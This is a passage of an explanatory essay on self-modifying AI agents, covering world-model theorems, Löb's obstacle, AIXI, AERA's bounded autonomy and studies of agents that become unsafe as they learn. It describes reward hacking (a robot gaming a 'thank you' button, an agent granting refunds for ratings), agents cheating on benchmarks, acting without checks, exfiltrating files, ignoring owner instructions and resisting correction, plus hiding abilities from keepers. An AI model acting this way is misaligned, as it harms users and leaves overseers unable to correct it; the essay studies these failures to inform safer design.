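For a *P* of 0.6 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 if the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, 0.07 with 101 steps and 0.02 with 1,001. An agent trained purely by trial and error must therefore have learned the information in a world model by the time it is this capable. Agents that optimise only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could put any useful limit on the transition probabilities by watching such an agent, even if it always acted optimally.

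They also tested the idea on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. An observer can still recover the model from a random agent's choices as long as δ is below one half. With a δ of 0.1, such an agent must press the better button more than half the time whenever that button's chance of success exceeds about 56%, so an observer who repeated the question often enough would still find the switch at six.

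The theorem proves that an agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The requirement is also demanding. If a delivery robot only ever chooses between two routes, its choices show only whether its success rate is above 0.75. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a robot whose wheels are wearing down.

### How far this reaches into the machine

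Transition probabilities describe what happens when a particular agent acts, so they include some facts about the agent, such as how well this robot handles this ramp. But the theorem doesn't require the robot to separate the effects of its tyres from those of the floor.

The theorem also doesn't require a model of the agent's own computation. It treats the agent as a rule that turns situations and goals into actions, and the rule takes no time or memory to apply. Virgo and colleagues' result covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady, but the model it attributes to them is of their environment. These results allow for a very capable agent that knows nothing about how it computes. The case for modelling computation comes from practical limits on time and memory, which all three theorems leave out.

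### Why a self-model can't be complete

A self-model is part of the machine it describes, so a complete one would have to describe itself, including its description of itself, and so on without end. A finite memory doesn't have room for that. Suppose a robot has 20 bits of memory and uses ten of them for a model of the whole memory. The memory can be in 1,048,576 states but the model in only 1,024, so each state of the model has to stand for 1,024 states of the memory on average.

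This limit applies to the machine's present state, which includes everything it has stored and is currently computing. It doesn't prevent a machine from knowing its own program. Programmers have written many short programs that print their own complete text. These programs store part of the text once and use it twice, first as something to print and then as a description of what has been printed.

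Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves a general version that holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not events involve chance. An observer can use a measurement result only if it affects the observer's own state. The key step, given in *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010), is that an observer inside a system can't tell apart two states of the whole system that leave the observer in the same state. Such pairs exist because the whole system contains more than the observer. Better sensors wouldn't help, because their readings must also affect the observer's state.

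An engineer with a larger computer doesn't face this limit and could copy the robot's entire memory. An outsider can therefore have better access to a machine's exact present state than the machine itself has, which is the reverse of privileged access.

In a related argument, Aerts claims in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* that even if an observer measures some property of itself perfectly, it can't establish by self-observation that the measurement was perfect. A second observer could check the first, but then something would have to check the second. The same would be true of a second instance of AERA that monitored the first. Aerts concludes only that a machine can't certify its own accuracy by self-observation, not that self-observation is usually wrong.

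Practical self-models avoid the problem because they are deliberately incomplete. The delivery robot's success rate of 0.6 summarises its whole history on the ramp. It leaves out countless differences between the robot's possible states, most of which don't matter for choosing a route. But such a summary can also leave out something important, such as whether the ramp was wet.

A delay also helps a machine know itself. AERA's internal inputs describe past runs of its models. A robot could also pause, copy its working memory to a disk and study the copy later. The copy could be complete and accurate even though the robot's state had since changed, but it would leave out the disk's own contents. The robot would have a full description of one part of itself at an earlier time, which is usually enough to diagnose a fault.

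### The Gödel machine

A machine that can't know its whole present state may still be able to prove facts about its program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the theoretical design that inspired the Darwin Gödel Machine, relies on such proofs to decide when to rewrite itself. Nivel and colleagues describe its two parts, a solver that works on the machine's tasks and a searcher that looks for a better version of the program and for a proof that it is better. The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the change.

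The proof starts from axioms, which are statements about the machine's hardware, environment and goals that it uses without proving. If an axiom is false, even a valid proof can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the delivery robot's axioms include the factory's success rate of 0.95. At that rate the ramp is always the better route, so the robot could prove that deleting its code for the safe route would free memory without slowing its deliveries. But its wheels are worn and its true rate is 0.6, so after deleting the code it would lose an average of six minutes per trip.

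Nivel and colleagues object mainly to the effort and time a Gödel machine would require. Either the designers must foresee enough to supply very powerful axioms, or the search will probably take far too long. The machine would also have to prove that every change its new version later makes will be beneficial. When they wrote in 2013, nobody had built a full Gödel machine.

### Trusting a successor

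The need to approve later changes in advance leads to a problem in logic. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving statements.

A consistent system can't prove in advance that everything it will ever prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this system proves the statement, then it is true" about a particular statement only if it can also prove the statement itself. Take the false statement 0 = 1. If a system could prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

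Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, apply this to machines that build their own successors. Suppose a machine takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with a faster machine that follows the same rule and also uses T. To approve the replacement, it would have to reason like this:

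1. The new machine will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Anything that T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the new machine does will be safe.

The old machine can prove step 1 by examining the new machine's program. But both machines reason in T, and by Löb's theorem T can't prove step 2. The old machine therefore can't approve a successor that is exactly as careful as it is. It could check every action the successor might take, but then there would be no point in building a faster machine.

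One workaround is for each machine to use a stronger formal system than its successor. If system T3 includes an axiom that T2's proofs are reliable, and T2 includes the same kind of axiom about T1, a machine that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2. That successor can approve one that uses T1, but the chain ends there. Each generation can also prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid the obstacle, but considered them only a partial solution. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

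The obstacle doesn't affect every change. A machine can prove, for example, that a new sorting routine always gives the same results as the old one, because that proof doesn't depend on trusting any future proofs. The obstacle arises when a change replaces the part of the machine that approves actions or later changes, which is where certainty matters most.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. With a good set of prices, no trader can make unlimited profits using an efficient strategy that risks only a limited amount.

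This condition forces the prices to reflect patterns. An example is the series of statements that the thousandth digit of pi is a 7, that the ten-thousandth digit is a 7, and so on. If their prices stayed at 50 cents and about one in ten turned out to be true, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling shares in each statement. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents unless a trader could efficiently find a better pattern.

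A method that satisfies the condition, called a logical inductor, recovers some of what Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. It learns to state its current probabilities accurately and to trust its future judgement. Roughly, if it assumes that its later probability for a statement will be at least 0.8, it now gives that statement a probability of at least about 0.8. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor doesn't prove that its later judgements will be right.

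The inductor can also handle a statement about its own probability, such as "the inductor's probability for this statement is below 0.5". Traders would profit by buying if the price were clearly below 50 cents, because the statement would be true, and by selling if the price were clearly above, because it would be false. The price therefore settles very close to 50 cents. The robot whose effort on a fragile parcel depended on its own forecast had no such value to settle on, because its behaviour changed abruptly at 0.5.

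These guarantees apply in the long run, with no general deadline for the probabilities to become good, and the published algorithm is far too slow for practical use. A logical inductor only forms beliefs, so a machine that used one to approve changes would still have to decide how much risk to accept. If it approved 100 changes that each had a 99% chance of being safe, and the risks were independent, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 37%.

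### Small changes tested in use

Nivel and colleagues avoid the need for proofs by having AERA add and delete small rules instead of replacing the whole program. AERA uses surprises as clues to what to change, so it doesn't have to search through possible programs. Because new rules also start with low reliability, Nivel and colleagues argue that AERA needs no protection against destructive rewriting. They accept that the surviving rules will be the best available but may not be the best possible.

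This suits an underspecified setting, where designers can't supply complete and correct axioms. The worn robot had to try the ramp to learn that its success rate was 0.6, because it couldn't have worked that out from the factory's figure of 0.95.

But this kind of evidence can come too late. Nivel and colleagues justify deleting a rule by saying that the system has already experienced "some bad resulting behavior". That is acceptable when a failure delays a delivery robot by 40 minutes, but they also had cars, power grids and industrial plants in mind, where a single failure could be a disaster.

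A good record doesn't rule out rare failures either. Showing with 95% confidence that a rule fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a machine that keeps learning may have changed many of its other rules by then. Giving new rules a low starting reliability offers less protection in an unusual situation, where a new rule may be the only one that applies.

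Nivel and colleagues also acknowledge that if the environment is deceptive or hostile, the system's observations may not give it what it needs to improve, in which case its changes will be useless. This is one of their reasons for wanting to add curiosity.

A machine could use each method for a different kind of claim. Before the machine runs a new planning routine, a proof might settle whether the routine always finishes within two seconds, since that is partly a question about the program. A proof about the program would not be enough to show that the resulting plans work on a real ramp, because that depends on the ramp.

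### Agents inside the world they predict

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can generate. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 as much.

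AIXI cannot correctly model itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and no computer can carry out its calculation exactly. In effect, the agent is outside the world and only exchanges actions and observations with it. A delivery robot built this way could learn that a wet ramp is slippery, but none of its hypotheses would correctly describe its own processor as an object on the ramp that could get wet and stop working.

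*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of AIXI called Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own behaviour. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI uses these predictions instead of searching every possible sequence of future actions. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million sequences. Self-AIXI compares only the five actions available now, estimating how well each would turn out if it then behaved as it predicts it will. Under suitable assumptions, it eventually does as well as AIXI, but it must still explore enough to learn how its environment works.

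Self-AIXI uses a self-model for some of its planning, but the agent's predictions about itself remain separate from its predictions about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) combines the two. Its agent considers whole computable universes that include the agent itself, and again favours the simpler ones.

This matters most when a world contains several such agents, because each has to predict others that are predicting it. Suppose two delivery robots that run the same program both need the last free charger. A universe in which one program controls both robots is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated programs, so each robot gives it more weight. Each robot would then expect that if it waits, the other will probably wait too.

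The theory makes such mutual predictions consistent by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. If a program is designed to do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering at random. The oracle allows the agents' hypotheses to include the world they are actually in, with all the agents inside it.

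However, the agent needs unlimited computing power, whereas Wang assumes that knowledge and resources are always insufficient. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this requirement as the most serious limitation of an earlier version of AIXI that used the same kind of oracle. The requirement also makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself, since it would gain nothing from faster code.

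## What keeps a self-changing machine within its designers' limits?

A machine that tests its own changes will keep the ones that serve its goals, so those goals need to stay fixed. Nivel and colleagues call their answer "bounded autonomy" and describe three kinds of limit. First, the machine's mission sets its goals and the constraints it must follow. Second, the architecture keeps parts of the program fixed, above all the part that manages motivations, because a machine that rewrote its motivations might remove the designers' constraints. Finally, every machine has limited time, memory, inputs and knowledge.

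Only the fixed architecture enforces the designers' limits. The mission describes what they want. Scarce resources restrict harmful and useful behaviour alike, and can make a machine less careful, because an overloaded AERA system may drop the job that would have predicted a collision.

Another goal can override even a fixed constraint. AERA represents constraints as drives, and when two goals conflict, the executive favours the one with the higher expected value. Suppose the delivery robot's constraint to keep the fire exit clear has an expected value of 0.5, and its goal of delivering a late parcel has one of 0.7. If the only quick plan blocks the exit for a minute, the robot will block it. The programmer can give the constraint a high likelihood, but its expected value also depends on its urgency, which depends on deadlines. When overloaded, AERA can also lower a drive's priority.

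The robot also has to predict the conflict. If none of its models links a parked trolley to a blocked exit, the constraint has no effect on its plans. Bas Steunebrink, one of AERA's designers, argued in a 2017 workshop talk that a machine can keep to ethical limits only if it understands how chains of actions lead to breaking them.

### The same drive, a different way to satisfy it

Suppose the delivery robot's drive is to satisfy its owner. No sensor can detect satisfaction, so the designers wrote a model by hand in which pressing a "thank you" button on the robot's screen indicates it. The robot can detect button presses but can't see inside the parcels. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it learns two ways of getting thanks.

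| Method | Thanks | Reliability | Contents intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive gently and show the button after the owner opens the parcel | 16 of 20 | 0.76 | 19 of 20 |
| Drive fast and show the button before the owner opens the parcel | 19 of 20 | 0.90 | 12 of 20 |

The robot will come to prefer the second method, though neither its drive nor the designers' model has changed. Its forecasts are also good, because it predicts thanks about nine times in ten and is thanked about that often. A tester who scored those forecasts would find the self-model accurate and not notice the broken crockery.

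The robot can't correct the designers' model from experience either, because it never observes satisfaction itself and so can't collect evidence against the assumption that thanks mean satisfaction. The designers could pick a better sign, such as a week without complaints, which would be harder to get with a broken parcel. But hundreds of other events would happen in that week, so the robot would have trouble working out which of its actions had mattered. It might also learn to favour customers who never complain.

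In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) accept that although the system can't delete a protected drive, careful programming can't rule out more sophisticated ways around it, such as the machine altering its own hardware. The robot with the button could get around its drive without altering its hardware. The researchers also doubt that designers are wise enough to specify a flawless goal, and they worry about a machine that perfectly optimises a flawed one. They raise this as an objection to proof-based designs, but it also applies to protected drives, because the protection preserves the designers' mistakes along with their intentions.

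### Instructions as evidence

According to Nivel and colleagues, no outside operator can control such a system directly. The system "can only take indirect instruction", which it has to evaluate using its current knowledge, as a person would.

This is useful when the machine knows more than the operator. If somebody in an office tells the delivery robot to take the ramp, but the robot can see a pallet on it, the robot should go the other way. This is also useful for machines that have to work for long periods without their designers, as Nivel and colleagues require.

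The drawback appears when the machine's knowledge is the problem. Suppose the owner tells the robot not to show the button until the parcel is open. AERA treats this instruction as one more input. It changes the robot's behaviour only if the robot processes it in time and has models that connect obeying it with a goal. The robot's record suggests that obeying will earn fewer thanks, so on that evidence it would be right to ignore the owner.

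The owner still has cruder options. A stop switch wired straight to the motors doesn't depend on the robot's judgement, but it only halts the robot. An engineer could delete the bad rule, which should be easier in AERA than in a neural network because AERA's rules are small and separate. But the robot could relearn it from the next few customers unless the engineer also changed the link between thanks and the drive.

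In his 2017 talk, Steunebrink argued that people can't control a machine much more powerful than they are, so such a machine has to control itself. Its values must therefore settle before it can stop people from switching it off, whether by force or by persuasion. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, a page about a research grant, also says that the machine should be compelled to protect these values against interference. But if the machine has mistakenly learned to value people's thanks instead of their satisfaction, it will resist the people trying to fix it. The proposal therefore depends heavily on finding mistakes early.

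### Raising a machine carefully

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI* (artificial general intelligence), propose bringing the machine up under supervision. They think mathematical guarantees are impossible for a system whose behaviour depends on what it experiences in an unknown environment. But any such system will start out ignorant and fairly harmless. Its developers can limit its resources and knowledge, keep it in a confined or virtual environment, and watch for signs that it is improving very quickly, acquiring hardware or learning dangerous skills. Meanwhile, the developers can teach it peaceful ways to reach its goals and the value of good relationships.

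A common objection is that a clever machine would hide its abilities or persuade its keepers to release it. Bieger and colleagues reply that a beginner couldn't do this, and that nobody expects a machine to go from harmless to threatening in a single step, so there will be time to intervene. This seems reasonable for the earliest stages. They are less convincing when they suggest that a machine is unlikely to consider using skills it has never been trained in, since these machines are meant to acquire skills that nobody taught them.

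*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* also relies on education, and adds a "test theory" for gauging how well a machine understands what it has learned, including its drives and constraints. As Kumar describes it, teachers would decide what to teach and in what order, test the machine's understanding, and then move on, teach the material again or rethink the approach. In the talk, Steunebrink said that every self-modification should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

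AERA already works largely this way, and the S1 experiments used its small, rated rules. The rest of the method seems untried. By October 2016, according to Kumar, the grant had produced papers, talks and unpublished requirements for teaching ethical values. Steunebrink had "tested" key parts of the method on conference audiences. OpenAERA's list of publications includes later work on evaluating a machine's understanding, but no title suggests an experiment on whether a taught machine stayed within its limits.

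The five properties also wouldn't help with the "thank you" button. The robot rates its rules by their results, and the rule to show the button early gets excellent results. That rule is revertible, but somebody would first have to notice that it was bad.

### Measuring what learning does to safe behaviour

There is more evidence on language-model agents, which usually start with some training to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined whether agents stay safe as they learn through memory, workflows, further training and tools.

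In the memory test, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and gave it harmful programming requests. In the workflow test, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving the way an agent solved ordinary programming exercises. The table shows percentages of harmful requests. The remedies were short instructions that told the first agent to treat memories only as reference material and the second to consider safety when choosing between answers.

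| | Before learning | After learning | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: carried out | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: carried out | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, had the agent attempt each task three times and choose the best answer. But the selection step favoured detailed answers, and detailed malware does more damage than a sketch of it. In one case, the agent chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

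Training on coding tasks of their own invention also made models less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in two models tracked over 200 training steps. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

The evidence on tools is weaker. In one test, agents made a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and later had to use it where it could be dangerous, such as on an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But the test has no baseline, and agents that wrote new code each time might have been just as careless. Another test, in which agents had to spot malicious code hidden in popular software projects, has the same problem. The best model refused only 7.28% of the projects, or 69.0% when explicitly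 told to check for safety.

### Refunds for ratings

One of the agents did almost exactly what the robot does with its button. It handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds, and Shao and colleagues gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, although nobody had changed its instructions. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

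This was a single simulated history, but the researchers also wrote 40 shorter ones covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, reassuring patients had earned good feedback, so the agent told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. Seven models given such memories made an unsafe choice in 71.8% of cases on average, and in no cases without memory. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material reduced the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the memories to be misleading, the figures measure how easily a bad record sways an agent, and give little evidence of how often agents build up such records by themselves.

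### Follow-ups in 2026

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since adopted the tests of memory and tools. Two other 2026 studies add detail about where the harm comes from.

Liang and colleagues' agents wrote overly broad notes after harmless chores. The researchers then measured how those notes affected high-stakes tasks, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of cases and Opus in 35–58%. In another experiment, agents made notes while correctly updating out-of-date software tests. These notes raised the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 cheated from 29% to 74% in a benchmark that can't be passed honestly, but barely affected Claude Fable 5.

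Unlike the users in these experiments, some users in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked their agents to do harmful things. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, somebody asks for the standard setup on a new computer, and the agent sends that person's files too.

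Researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. Each agent did a mix of malicious and harmless tasks, then three harmless tasks in a new session, carrying over only its saved skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the malicious requests rather than from learning itself. In two combinations studied more closely, three malicious tasks raised harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

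The proposed remedy, SafeEvolve, checks a skill when the agent writes it, deletes the unsafe parts, and withdraws the skill if it later leads to harm. The table shows results for one agent with two learning methods, as percentages of new-session tasks.

| Protection | Caused harm | Completed the useful task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve with checks on usefulness | 5.3 | 52.0 |
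| SecureClaw, an existing security tool | 4.7 | 60.0 |

All three protections clearly reduced harm. They differed by only one or two tasks in 150, so SafeEvolve is not proven better than SecureClaw at reducing harm, and it reduced useful work more. It was better at keeping unsafe skills from being retrieved, with a retrieval rate of 8.7% against 24.7%.

### What a test before deployment covers

Suppose a customer service agent handles every test request safely before release, when its memory is empty. After 60 rounds of work, what it has stored there may lead it to refund anyone who might give it five stars, even if its language model and instructions haven't changed.

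Regular retesting would catch a gradual decline like the one during training, but if an agent suddenly went wrong just after a test, the problem would go unnoticed until the next one. Checking every new note or skill avoids that delay, but reading the text isn't enough, because Liang and colleagues found that a note's breadth didn't consistently predict how unsafe the agent became. A tester would have to run the agent with the new note on tasks quite unlike the one that produced it.

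Tests done before release remain valid for the parts of a machine that can't change. Engineers could verify that AERA's learning program can't delete a drive, and this would remain true unless someone found a way around the protection. But they couldn't predict which methods of getting thanks the robot would discover after release.

Designers could test how the machine learns by running many copies through different simulated histories, including some in which bad behaviour earns praise, and measuring what each copy does afterwards. Shao and colleagues did this on a small scale with their refund agent. The results would apply to a deployed machine only if its real customers resembled the simulated ones, and in an underspecified setting the designers can't know that in advance.
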